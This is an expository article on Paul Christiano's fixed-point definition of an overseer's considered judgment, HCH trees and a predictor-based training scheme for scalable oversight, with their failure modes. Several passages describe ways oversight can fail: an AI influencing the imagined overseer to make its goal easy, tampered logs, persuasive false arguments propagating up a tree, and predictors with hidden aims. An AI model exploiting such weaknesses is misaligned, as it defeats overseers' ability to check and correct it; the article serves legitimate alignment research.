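# Predicting an Overseer's Considered Judgment, and Impossibility Results for Oversight

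## What an overseer's considered judgment is

In AI safety research, an overseer's considered judgment is the answer that someone supervising an AI system would give to a question after long reflection, with reliable help on every smaller question that came up. Nobody has that much time or help, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the idea exactly and showed how a strong enough prediction program could compute it. The construction bears on a question that has become practical: when an AI system is more capable than the people who check its work, is good checking impossible in principle or only hard to arrange?

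The underlying difficulty is judging work one could not have produced. Mathematicians faced an extreme case on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that offered full or partial solutions to long-open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). People read research mathematics much more slowly than the model produced these results. Each result took it three hours on average, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

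Some of the results come with a proof in Lean, a formal language whose checking program verifies every logical step. Others have no such proof, and somebody has to read them, since OpenAI warns in the index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, predict that "the finite supply of human attention will lose the race" to sort the good from the bad. Friedman believes what Lean has verified, but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't reached it by following the proof.

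Mathematics is an easier case because Lean can check formal proofs. No equivalent tool exists for a legal contract, a research plan or a proposal for what a company should do next year. The only standard for those is what a sensible person would conclude after examining them thoroughly enough, which nobody can do.

An *overseer* is the person or group whose judgment trains or checks an AI system. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work the overseer could not evaluate unaided. So far these methods appear mostly in research papers. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using them in production.

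In computer science, a *learned predictor* is a trained model that outputs what is likely to come next in a sequence, as a language model does with text. The predictor that matters for oversight outputs what the overseer would answer. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any question of a stated kind in a single step, by unspecified means. Theorists use oracles to study what would become possible if such answers were always available.

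Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, distinguishes between solving a problem and checking a solution. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the input length n (n² steps, for example, rather than 2ⁿ). NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check that fast when given the right evidence. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is quick to check even if it took a long time to complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it runs. A typical one is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A single winning line of play proves very little, since the opponent can deviate at every turn. Each class contains the one before it. *An Approach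 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, uses these classes as an analogy for oversight. Moving from an overseer who demonstrates good work to one who only evaluates it resembles moving from P to NP. Just as some problems lie outside NP, some AI output may be too difficult for a human even to evaluate.

### The definition

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano starts his definition from the observation that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends on the competence of each member, and so on. It would help to know the right answers to all these related questions before starting on the main one, so Christiano supposes that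 we do and considers what follows.

Questions and answers are files on a particular computer, each at most one gigabyte. The proof that considered judgments exist depends on this size limit. Suppose the computer has a function J that reads a question file and immediately writes an answer file. At this stage, J can be any function, including one that returns rubbish.

The overseer gets a question Q and a few days to answer it. During that time, the overseer can think, write programs, run experiments, talk to a friend, and call J on any question, including Q itself, as often as time allows. At the end, the overseer writes an answer file.

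The contents of that file depend on Q and on how J behaves. They also depend on circumstances such as the overseer's mood, the weather and which friend answers the phone, but Christiano holds these constant, with "the same two days unfolding over and over again" for every question. The procedure therefore defines a new function, R[J], which maps each question to the answer the overseer gives when free to consult J.

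R[J] should be an improvement on J, or at least no worse, because an overseer with nothing to add can simply pass on J's answer. Suppose, though, that for some particular J the few days of work change nothing. On every question, J already returns what the overseer would write after consulting J. Then

J = R[J],

and J, in Christiano's terms, reflects the overseer's considered judgment. Mathematicians call a J with this property a *fixed point* of R.

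The definition is circular in the way an equation is, since it makes a considered judgment the answer one would give with access to one's considered judgments. The equation x = 1 + x/2 has x on both sides, but its only solution is 2. Other equations have no solution, such as x = x + 1, or many, such as x = x, which is true of every number. The questions of whether a solution exists and whether there is only one also apply to J = R[J], and they turn out rather differently.

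### Why there is always at least one

In a single sentence, Christiano uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that J exists, though it may have to be randomised. The full argument is worth spelling out because it uses each condition in the definition.

The size limit is one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, so the number of possible files is a little under 2 to the power 8,000,000,001. This number, which we call N, is enormous but finite.

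A randomised J gives each possible answer to a question a probability and draws from those probabilities each time someone calls it. We can write J as a very large table with a row for each question and a column for each answer, where no entry is negative and every row adds up to 1. A non-random function is the special case with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Any weighted average of two such tables is another such table, so the set of all of them is convex, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set is also compact, because every entry is between 0 and 1 and the limit of any convergent sequence of these tables is also in the set.

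The procedure R takes one table, J, and produces another, R[J]. The entry of R[J] for a question Q and an answer A is the probability that the overseer, given Q, ends up writing A. The overseer and the overseer's programs have time for only a limited number of calls to J in the few days, so any one course of events is a finite list of questions to J and replies from J, with the overseer's own choices in between. Its probability is the product of the entries of J for those replies and the probabilities of those choices. Adding up the probabilities of every course of events that ends in A gives a polynomial in the entries of J. Polynomials are continuous, so a small change in J produces only a small change in R[J].

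By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a non-empty compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space into itself maps at least one point to itself. The map that takes J to R[J] meets these conditions, so at least one table J satisfies J = R[J].

Continuity depends on the overseer using J as a black box and learning about it only through its replies. Suppose an overseer could look up J's exact probabilities, and answered a certain question "yes" when J's probability of "yes" was below one half and "no" otherwise. The overseer's answer would then jump at one half, Brouwer's theorem would not apply, and no J would satisfy the equation. Black-box access rules out such overseers, because a finite number of calls can never reveal a probability exactly.

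For a single yes-or-no question, the theorem can be drawn as a graph. J is then a number p, the probability that it returns "yes", and the overseer's way of working turns p into another probability, g(p). If we plot g against p in a unit square, the curve runs without a break from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where g(p) = p, somewhere. Each point where it does is a fixed point. The curve may touch the diagonal once, or several times, or lie along it.

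### Chess, a contrary question and a copied answer

Christiano uses the example of deciding whether White wins from a given chess position with best play on both sides. Unless the position is already checkmate, the overseer lists the legal moves and asks J whether White wins from each resulting position. If it is White's turn, the overseer answers "yes" if J returns "yes" for at least one move, and if it is Black's turn, only if J returns "yes" for every move. If the position is checkmate, the overseer can see who has won without asking J. The overseer can do all of this within an afternoon.

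Suppose for now that the rules limit the length of the game and that each question records how many moves remain. Then we can prove by induction that any J with J = R[J] plays perfect chess. The overseer answers correctly about finished games without J's help, so R[J] is correct about them, and therefore so is J. If J is correct about every position with at most n moves left, then an overseer who consults J is correct about every position with n + 1 moves left. So R[J] is correct about those positions, and therefore so is J. The overseer never looks more than one move ahead. Since every fixed point is correct on these questions, all fixed points agree on them.

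The same method works for any computation that fits in a gigabyte of memory, however long it runs. To find the result of a computation C, the overseer runs C for one step to get C′, then asks J for the result of C′. If C eventually halts, J must return the right result.

Now suppose the overseer receives a contrary question Q, asks J that same Q, and answers "yes" exactly when J returns "no". No non-random J can be a fixed point here, because the overseer always gives the opposite answer. The curve is g(p) = 1 − p, which meets the diagonal only at p = 1/2, so the one fixed point is a J that returns "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The overseer still contradicts J's reply every time, but swapping two equally likely answers leaves their probabilities unchanged. When J has to be random, "reflection changes nothing" is therefore a statement about probabilities and need not hold for any individual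 answer. Christiano needed the qualification about randomised functions because of cases like this.

The last case is an overseer who receives Q, asks J the same Q, and copies out the reply. Here g(p) = p, so the curve lies on the diagonal and every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Likewise, if the answer can be any file, every file is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a considered judgment exists, and in this case there are many, but the overseer has contributed nothing to any of them.

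Even an overseer who takes care at every step can end up copying, because the steps can form a loop. For example, a chess game can return to an earlier position. If the questions don't include a move count, the answer for position A may depend on the answer for position B, which depends in turn on the answer for A. Christiano notes that such a loop "could be incorrectly assigned any value" when the right verdict is a draw. A computation that cycles forever causes the same problem.

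Consulting J more often does not help either. If the overseer asks J the question three times and takes the majority reply, then g(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1, so a J that always returns "yes" and a J that always returns "no" both pass. A small amount of independent work is enough to determine the answer. Suppose the overseer copies J 99% of the time and works the question out alone the other 1%, in which case they reach "yes" with probability q. The condition becomes p = 0.99p + 0.01q, and the only solution is p = q.

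Christiano describes a search strategy that uses this arithmetic. When asked for the best design for something, the overseer looks for a good one, then asks J the same question ("What is the best design?") and keeps the better of the two. If the overseer's own search finds the best design with probability e, a fixed point must return it with probability p = e + (1 − e)p. This forces p = 1 whenever e is above zero, even if e is one in a billion. The calculation assumes that the overseer can recognize the better design. The algebra is the same if "best" is replaced with "most convincing", so a considered judgment can exist without being good. Christiano calls the approach dangerous.

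### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano later illustrated the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which first appeared in January 2016, with a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

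As an equation, this is J = R[J] again, with Hugh as the overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes the link explicit in different notation. It uses Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and describes HCH as the fixed point of Amp and as "a massive tree of humans consulting each other to answer questions."

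The tree adds a direction, with questions travelling down from each person to the copies below and answers travelling back up. One can build it a layer at a time, starting with an arbitrary function J₀ at the bottom (say, one that always returns a blank file), then adding a layer of people above it to get R[J₀], another to get R[R[J₀]], and so on. The three questions behave differently as the tree grows. With chess, once there are more layers than moves left in the game, the answer at the top is correct and does not depend on J₀. With the contrary question, the answer flips at every layer and never settles. If J₀ returns "yes", the answer at the top is "yes" when the number of layers is even and "no" when it is odd. (Brouwer's coin toss is still a solution of the equation, but a tree that starts from a definite answer does not reach it.) With copying, the answer at the top is whatever J₀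 returned.

Richard_Kennaway, a reader of the post, asked how the recursion ever ends. Another reader, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail, and that if Hugh just passes the question along, the result is "an infinite tower that never does any work." In the strategies that succeed, Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. He can also pass down the list of questions already open above him, so that a copy further down notices when a question repeats, and copies can report back that they made no progress. cousin_it pointed out that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. paulfchristiano conceded that if the questions are not well-founded (some chain of sub-questions never ends), then "HCH isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H". Christiano added that one has to work to rule out bad solutions, and that no method will magically avoid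 them.

The tree and the fixed point therefore describe the same thing when a question breaks down into ever smaller pieces. For other questions, a family of functions satisfies the fixed-point definition, so "the" overseer's considered judgment is a convenient shorthand that has to be justified case by case.

In the same discussion, cousin_it proposed a finite tree of ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work, done by people who each see only their own fragment. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus.

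### Rawls's reflective equilibrium

Christiano describes an overseer for whom J = R[J] as having reached a reflective equilibrium, which is the political philosopher John Rawls's term for a method of working out one's moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that one starts from considered judgments, which for Rawls are judgments made with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get things right, by someone who is well informed, not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the result. One then looks for general principles that would account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, one may revise either, and one reaches equilibrium when the two agree. The full version of the method requires weighing every plausible set of principles and all the relevant arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever reach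 equilibrium this way, but allowing free calls to J amounts to supposing that someone has.

Rawls's method starts from considered judgments, whereas Christiano's ends with them. Rawls also calls firm convictions "provisional fixed points", by which he means convictions held fixed for now but open to revision, rather than solutions to an equation. The two accounts are more alike on uniqueness. Rawls accepted that even a single person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the initial judgments or the course of reflection could affect the result. Philosophers who defend the method can accept this, since two conflicting views may be equally justified, but it is harder to accept for someone building a machine that will consult J and act on the answer.

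### Amplified oversight

The ideal also appears, with an addition, in Google DeepMind's plans. The company calls its research on the problem *amplified oversight*, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats as another term for scalable oversight. As Shah and colleagues (2025) state the aim, a human who is given an input to a superhuman AI system and the system's output should provide feedback as good as they could give if they understood all the reasons the system produced that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

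Unlimited reflection is the same ideal as Christiano's. The requirement to understand the system's reasons has no counterpart in J = R[J], because there the overseer consults only their own judgment and no other mind's reasons could be hidden from them. Shah and colleagues need this requirement for systems like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can make excellent moves for reasons that a human watching the board does not see. Reflection alone might eventually uncover those reasons, as it does with chess, but only by redoing all of the system's work.

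They propose using AI systems to point out the reasons. In their example, an AI system drafts a contract several thousand pages long, and even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. A second AI system, trained to find flaws, can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines are really flawed. As in the chess example, a human answers one small question and something else handles the rest. But here the help comes from systems that may be mistaken or dishonest, whereas J by definition returns the overseer's own conclusions.

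Help of that kind also tempts people to copy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, also from Google DeepMind, had people check the factual accuracy of AI output with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant made the checkers more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. A checker who always defers to the assistant is in the same position as the overseer who copies J, endorsing whatever the assistant concludes, whether right or wrong.

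## Computing considered judgment with a perfect predictor

Brouwer's theorem shows that a considered judgment J exists, but it gives no practical way to find one. The table of J's probabilities is far too large for any computer to store. Christiano's construction, in the same Arbital post as the definition, avoids storing the table by training a program to predict what the overseer answers and using each prediction as a reply from J. If the predictions are perfect, J = R[J] follows from how the program gets its training data.

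### What the predictor does

Christiano calls the program Predict(). It takes a sequence of observations and outputs a prediction of the next one. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of bits. The program updates these probabilities as observations arrive and samples its prediction from them. If "yes" has a probability of 70%, the program outputs "yes" 70% of the time rather than every time.

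A predictor is perfect if its probabilities match those of the process that produces the next observation. It can still guess wrong, as it will half the time when predicting flips of a fair coin.

Sampling from the predictor's probabilities has an advantage over always giving the most likely answer. A commenter on Arbital imagined an important remark that a human would make in at least one round out of 100. Because the remark is unlikely in any single round, a program that always gives the most likely answer would leave it out of all 100, which could be catastrophic. A program that samples would make the remark about as often as the human does.

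### The first version

The system keeps a log, L. It begins with enough material for Predict() to build a good model of the world, and after that it contains questions, each followed by an answer. Predict(L) is the predicted next entry, and L + Q is the log with question Q added at the end. Since an answer always follows a question, Christiano can define

J(Q) = Predict(L + Q).

This is the answer that Predict() expects to see if someone adds Q to the log. Nobody has to add it.

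When a user asks a question Q₀, the system first makes a random choice. With probability 99%, it calls Predict() once, returns J(Q₀) and leaves the log alone. With probability 1%, it runs a training episode:

1. The system computes J(Q₀), as usual.
2. It generates a random question Q.
3. The overseer spends a few days answering Q and can call J freely. Each call to J takes only one call to Predict(), and the log does not change during this time. The overseer's answer is R[J](Q).
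4. The system adds Q and R[J](Q) to the end of the log.

The log stays the same throughout step 3, so J is a single fixed function while the overseer works. Because of step 4, whenever Q comes at the end of L, the next entry is always R[J](Q). A perfect predictor that reads L + Q must therefore output R[J](Q), with the right probabilities if the overseer's answer is partly random. J(Q) is defined as the predictor's output on L + Q, so J(Q) = R[J](Q). This is true of every Q because step 2 can produce any question.

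The overseer's answers depend on the predictor, and the predictor has to match those answers, which it can do perfectly only at a fixed point. No part of the system searches for one. If R has several fixed points, the argument doesn't determine which one the system reaches. After step 4 the log is longer and J is a slightly different function, so the argument applies again to the new log.

### Why random questions fail

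Christiano then points out that this version fails if Predict() is less than perfect. The log contains only random questions and their answers, and almost every random file is meaningless. "What should I do?" has 17 characters, or 136 bits at eight bits per character, so 136 coin flips would produce it about once in 10⁴¹ attempts. One training episode every second since the Big Bang would give fewer than 10¹⁸ episodes.

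A predictor could therefore be right about 99.999% of random questions by learning what the overseer writes in response to gibberish, and still be wrong about every meaningful question. More training doesn't help, because meaningful questions never come up, so nothing corrects the predictor's mistakes on them.

A second difficulty would affect even a perfect predictor. J(Q) predicts what the overseer would write if Q had come up as a random training question. Christiano asks what people would do if they flipped 100,000 coins and the results spelled out a sensible question about the methodology of science. They might conclude, correctly, that something fishy was going on. One hopes they would still answer sensibly, but nobody can test this because the situation never occurs.

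Christiano links this difficulty to problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev raised with "an earlier definition of enlightened judgment", but does not restate them. The earlier definition is probably the one in Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 21, 2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a goal by describing a process that would determine it. Christiano's process was to put an emulation of a human brain in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, then adopt whatever values it eventually settled on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

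An emulated person in such an environment, like the person with the coins, could work out that their situation is artificial, and their answers might change as a result. Readers of the 2012 proposal also worried that the AI pursuing the goal could influence the imagined person's decision, and so end up with a goal that was easy to satisfy. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports another argument, which Christiano agreed was serious, but leaves out the details because they involved a topic that the forum LessWrong had banned. One reply describes the danger as blackmail, in which an outside agent uses threats to take control of an AI that wasn't designed to resist them.

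The construction with Predict() came after the 2012 definition. Christiano probably wrote it by February 2, 2016, the edit date on the index of the series it belongs to, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*.

### The second version

The repair is to train Predict() on the kinds of questions that J actually receives. Nobody has a list of these in advance, so Christiano has Predict() generate them. Each new item in the log now starts with a tag. After a 0 comes a question and then its answer. After a 1 comes a question alone. J becomes

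J(Q) = Predict(L + [0] + Q),

while Predict(L + [1]) produces a question of the kind that J tends to get. As before, 99% of questions lead to a single call to Predict(), and 1% lead to a training episode:

1. The system computes J(Q₀).
2. It draws a training question Q from Predict(L + [1]).
3. The overseer answers Q with free use of J, which gives R[J](Q).
4. The system picks a question Q* at random from all those that J answered in steps 1 and 3. With probability 1/2 it adds 0, Q and R[J](Q) to the log. Otherwise it adds 1 and Q*.

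For example, suppose an airline planner asks how long tonight's flight to Lisbon will take, and this happens to trigger an episode. J gives the planner an estimate. Predict(L + [1]) then produces the question "How long do planes wait to land at Lisbon in fog?" The overseer works on it for two days, asks J four smaller questions about runways, schedules and past delays, and writes "About 25 minutes." J has now answered five questions, one from the planner and four from the overseer. The system picks one of the five at random, say "How many planes can land there per hour in fog?", and tosses a fair coin.

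If the coin comes up heads, the system logs a 0, the question about waiting times and the overseer's answer, "About 25 minutes." Predict() learns from this how the overseer answers. If the coin comes up tails, the system discards the overseer's answer and logs only a 1 and the question about planes per hour, which is one of the questions that came up during the two days of work. Predict() uses this entry to learn what J gets asked.

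If Predict() is perfect, the questions it produces after a 1 have the same distribution as Q*. The overseer therefore trains it on the same mixture of questions that J must answer during these episodes. The earlier proof that J = R[J] still works, but only for questions that have some chance of coming up. This setup also helps with the case of the person who reads a question off 100,000 coins, because the overseer now expects to see a sensible training question.

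The pool from which the system picks Q* must always include the user's question. If the pool contained only the overseer's sub-questions, Predict() could keep producing a question whose only sub-question is itself. It would then make perfect predictions without ever learning about anything users wanted to know.

A simplified case shows how much training each question gets. Suppose users always ask the same question, and the overseer asks J nine new questions when answering any question. The pool then holds ten questions, so the user's question makes up 1/10 of the training mixture. Each of its nine sub-questions makes up 1/100, each of their sub-questions 1/1,000, and so on. A question six layers below the user's makes up one ten-millionth of the mixture.

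### What it costs the overseer

A million questions lead to about 10,000 training episodes. At two days each, that is 20,000 days of work, or 80 years for one person who works 250 days a year. This averages about ten minutes per question. Only about 5,000 of the overseer's answers end up in the log.

Christiano expected to reduce this further. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a similar arrangement where a machine consults a person with a probability of perhaps 0.001% and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said. At that rate, a million questions would require about ten consultations, or 20 days of work. Because consultations are so rare, the person can spend much longer on each one than would be practical if the machine had to wait for a reply to every question.

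The probability can't fall to zero, for two reasons. People who are rarely consulted forget what they are supposed to do, although one person could stay in practice by covering thousands of machines. The predictor also needs some evidence about how the person judges. A capable predictor could get much of this evidence indirectly. If it has heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can expect that person to object to a plan to drop them. A weak predictor may need regular consultations.

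Fewer consultations also mean that mistakes last longer. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee a limit on a learner's mistakes, but the limit applies only to mistakes that bring the learner a bad result. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* explains that if the overseer gives feedback on a random 1% of decisions, the learner makes 99 bad decisions on average before each one that gets corrected. With feedback on 0.001% of decisions, it makes about 100,000.

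### What average accuracy buys

Suppose that questions have definite answers, and that a reply from J is wrong if it differs from what the overseer would have written. Suppose also that J is wrong on 0.01% of the questions in its training mixture, and that an overseer calls J 1,000 times while answering one question. The expected number of wrong replies is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, so the overseer gets no wrong replies at least 90% of the time, whether or not the errors are correlated. The first version does not guarantee this, because all of the errors could fall on the meaningful questions.

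This result is weaker than it looks, because it compares J with an overseer who also relies on J. Suppose each overseer makes 1,000 calls, and one wrong reply is enough to ruin an answer. At the bottom of the tree, overseers answer without help, and J gets 0.01% of those questions wrong. One layer up, as many as 10% of overseers receive at least one wrong reply. Two layers up, an overseer could get about 100 ruined answers back. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* similarly concludes that the best available prediction of a human's answer to a single question does not in general lead to good predictions of HCH, the whole tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Overseers therefore need methods that still work when some replies are wrong.

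J can be accurate on average and still get a rare but very important question wrong. Suppose one call in 10,000 is about whether to do something irreversible, such as deleting a hospital's records. If J always gets this question wrong and every other question right, its error rate is only 0.01%.

Training may also take a very long time to correct J on such a question. An episode happens once in 100 calls, and half of the episodes add an answer to the log. If a question makes up a share s of the training mixture, users therefore make 200/s calls on average before the log contains the overseer's answer to it. In the simplified case with nine sub-questions, that is 2,000 calls for the user's own question and two billion for a question six layers down.

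Arbital gives an example from a related proposal. Someone asks an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the system if the three answers are consistent. The process then picks one of the halves at random, splits it in two, and continues until it reaches a single number, which the overseer checks by hand. A system that would pass every possible check must answer every question correctly.

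Suppose that the system wrongly treats 1 as prime. There are 1,007 primes in the range, so the answer should be "odd", but the system counts 1,008 and answers "even". The final check has a 1 in 8,000 chance of testing the number 1, so the system will give the wrong answer about 8,000 times on average before anyone corrects it.

*Active learning for opaque predictors* distinguishes the problem of a predictor that may keep making mistakes in situations the overseer rarely checks from that of a predictor that may make only a few mistakes, but with catastrophic consequences. The post treats the first problem as more fundamental, and asks whether the predictor's own output could show which questions most need an overseer's attention. One proposal, in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, is to run several predictors and ask the human when they disagree. Since they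 might disagree when the system can't wait for an answer, it would also look ahead for questions they will disagree on. This would work only if at least one predictor gets the rare question right.

Testing in advance also has limits. A red team, which searches for inputs that make a system fail, can need a prohibitive amount of computation when failures are extremely rare, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Users may also try inputs that the red team never considered. Researchers now often treat rare catastrophes as a separate problem. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler divides the difficulty of alignment into scalable oversight and avoiding such catastrophes, and credits the division to Christiano.

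### Predictions that depend on themselves

To predict the overseer's answer, Predict() has to predict a person who is consulting Predict(). A program that did this by simulating every step would have to simulate its own calls and the calls nested inside them, and it would never finish if the questions formed a loop. Christiano thought this self-reference would take some work to formalise but posed no fundamental problem. If someone asks Predict() to predict what it won't predict, it can give every answer the same probability. *Active learning for opaque predictors* suggests modelling such predictors as reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves use the device. They answer at random when no definite answer would be consistent.

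Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with. When an overseer copies J's reply to a yes-or-no question, the reply goes into the log as the correct answer, and Predict() uses it to make the next prediction. For example, a very simple predictor might start as if it had seen one "yes" and one "no", then give each answer with a probability proportional to how often it has seen it (a process known as Pólya's urn). After 100 logged answers, every possible number of "yes" answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The system might settle at around 90% "yes" in one run and 20% in another, but no test of the predictor's accuracy could reveal a problem, because its probabilities would have been exactly right at every step of both runs.

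If the overseer works independently 1% of the time, J has only one fixed point, q, the probability that this independent work ends in "yes". But a predictor that only counts would approach q very slowly. After n logged answers, the expected gap between its probability and q is roughly proportional to n^(−0.01), so halving the gap takes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many answers. A perfect predictor would have a model of how the overseer works and could solve for q directly. The uniqueness of the fixed point is therefore little evidence that an ordinary learning program will find it.

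### The assumptions

The largest assumption is that the predictor is perfect. Since every fixed point plays perfect chess and gets long computations right, a perfect Predict() must do the same in a single call. If the limit on file size grows with the problem, one call can solve any problem in PSPACE. No known program can do that in a reasonable time. Predict() has to do this computation itself, because the overseer's one-step answers only specify what to compute.

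The argument also depends on several other conditions:

- **Predict() cannot foresee the random choice that triggers an episode.** J(Q) predicts what the overseer would write if an episode took place. If Predict() already knew that none was coming, it would have to reason from something it knew to be false, and its answer could be strange. Christiano considers this assumption very mild, since even Predict()'s predictions of itself could serve as a source of randomness.
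- **The log is up to date.** The definition of J holds the overseer's circumstances constant, but real episodes take place on different days. If the answer depends on this morning's news and the log stops last week, Predict() may give a sensible answer to last week's question. Christiano suggests adding sensor readings to the log continuously.
- **The log contains what the overseer actually wrote.** Predict() predicts the next entry, whatever its origin. If someone could tamper with the file, a perfect predictor would predict the tampering as well.
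- **The overseer takes every episode seriously.** J reproduces the overseer's answers even when the overseer is bored or has forgotten the instructions.
- **Predict() does nothing but predict.** A trained program might have aims of its own, which the proof leaves out.

Christiano concludes that, for anyone who trusts the definition of considered judgment, a machine that asks J "What should I do?" and follows the answer is almost as good as one that acts optimally. *Active learning for opaque predictors* is more cautious and calls it an open question whether any scheme of this kind would work, even with perfect predictions.

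## Whether considered judgment would give good answers

If the overseer is gullible, careless or wrong about what matters, a machine that perfectly predicts the overseer's considered judgment will reproduce those faults. Christiano raised several such worries in the post that set out the definition, and other researchers have added to them.

### Universality

Christiano expects that a four-year-old asked about political economy, even with a few days to answer and unrestricted calls to the child's own J, would give an answer no better than their first reaction, because the child doesn't know which smaller questions to ask and couldn't use the replies. An adult with only a few seconds for each question would also do badly. Since the procedure doesn't help the four-year-old, someone much wiser than us might find an adult's considered judgment just as poor.

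Christiano replies that adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have time to act on the answer. The overseer can use J to find a method, then to identify the method's flaws and anything else they have overlooked. In chess, the four-year-old would play terribly even with J, but an adult who used it to go patiently through the moves would play perfectly.

Computers have a similar threshold. A machine with a few basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory, but a simple pocket calculator can never run a chess program. Christiano calls the equivalent property of reasoners *universality*, and thinks there is a good chance that adults have it outside chess and mathematics as well. If they don't, their considered judgment is probably still much wiser than their ordinary judgment. It won't contain facts for which they have no evidence, such as the exact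 weight of Mars, but J's answer to "What should I do?" can always be to run an experiment.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano compares a question-answering system A with an arbitrary computation C. He starts with everything that C could reasonably be said to believe, judging by its behaviour. For example, a chess program's moves may imply that it considers a certain line lost for White. A is universal if, for every C, a version of A with suitable resources (ideally only slightly more than C has) is better informed than C.

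"Better informed" means that an onlooker would always side with A. If E stands for the onlooker's expectations, the condition is

E[X | Φ] = E[A's estimate of X | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the estimates of A and C. If the onlooker learns that A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C puts it at 20%, the onlooker should expect rain with a probability of about 70%.

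The difficult case is a C that tests huge numbers of small programs on labelled photographs, keeps the one that labels them best, and runs it on new photographs. The winning program's record is a good reason to trust it, even if nobody knows why it works. To compete, an HCH tree has to recover whatever knowledge the program relies on. If the program uses an explicit rule, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the tree can assess how well the rule explains the past data and conclude that it is probably true. If the program simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside, the tree must also learn to translate facts about atoms into facts about what Alice thinks.

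It would therefore be evidence against universality if a method kept predicting correctly for reasons that no tree could reconstruct, and evidence for it if deeper trees kept giving better answers to questions where somebody else knows the truth. Even then, whether the trees counted as universal would depend on who was assessing them. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from the viewpoint of somebody who knows things Alice doesn't.

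A more basic objection in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* is that no existing model of reasoners with limited computing power shows that HCH would work. Even with such a model, it would be hard to show that humans fit it. Christiano replied that a formal proof was unlikely, and hoped instead for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence.

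### Answers that reproduce themselves

Suppose that anyone who reads a certain text V then writes V as their own answer, whatever the question. A J that always returns V is then a fixed point, because an overseer who consults it reads V and writes V. Christiano considers this extreme case unlikely. There may be no such text, and the overseer can answer some questions without consulting J. In a weaker, more plausible version, a misleading answer spreads through a network of related questions and changes a little on the way.

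Exhaustive search makes misleading answers much easier to find. Suppose only one false argument in a billion would fool the overseer. Among a trillion false arguments, about a thousand would, and an overseer who asks for the most convincing argument may well get one of those.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that a large HCH tree performs a search like this even if nobody intends it. Someone deep in the tree ignores their question and instead replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, and gives an argument. The person above finds the argument compelling and passes it on. In a tree with exponentially many people, many send such messages, and those that reach the top are the ones people most want to pass on, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if everyone is honest and doing their best.

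Christiano's main defence is that the overseer can call J without limit, and so can examine every argument at enormous length, for example by searching for the best objection to it and then for the best reply to that objection. But J also produces these objections and replies, and a J that always returns V also returns V when asked what is wrong with V.

If scrutiny isn't enough, Christiano would allow only well-founded questions, whose chains of sub-questions always end. A J that always returns V is no longer a fixed point, because the overseer answers the simplest questions correctly without reading anything from J. V can appear only if somebody writes it, by accident or as the result of a search. But the restriction also rules out the strategy of asking J the original question again and keeping the better of two designs.

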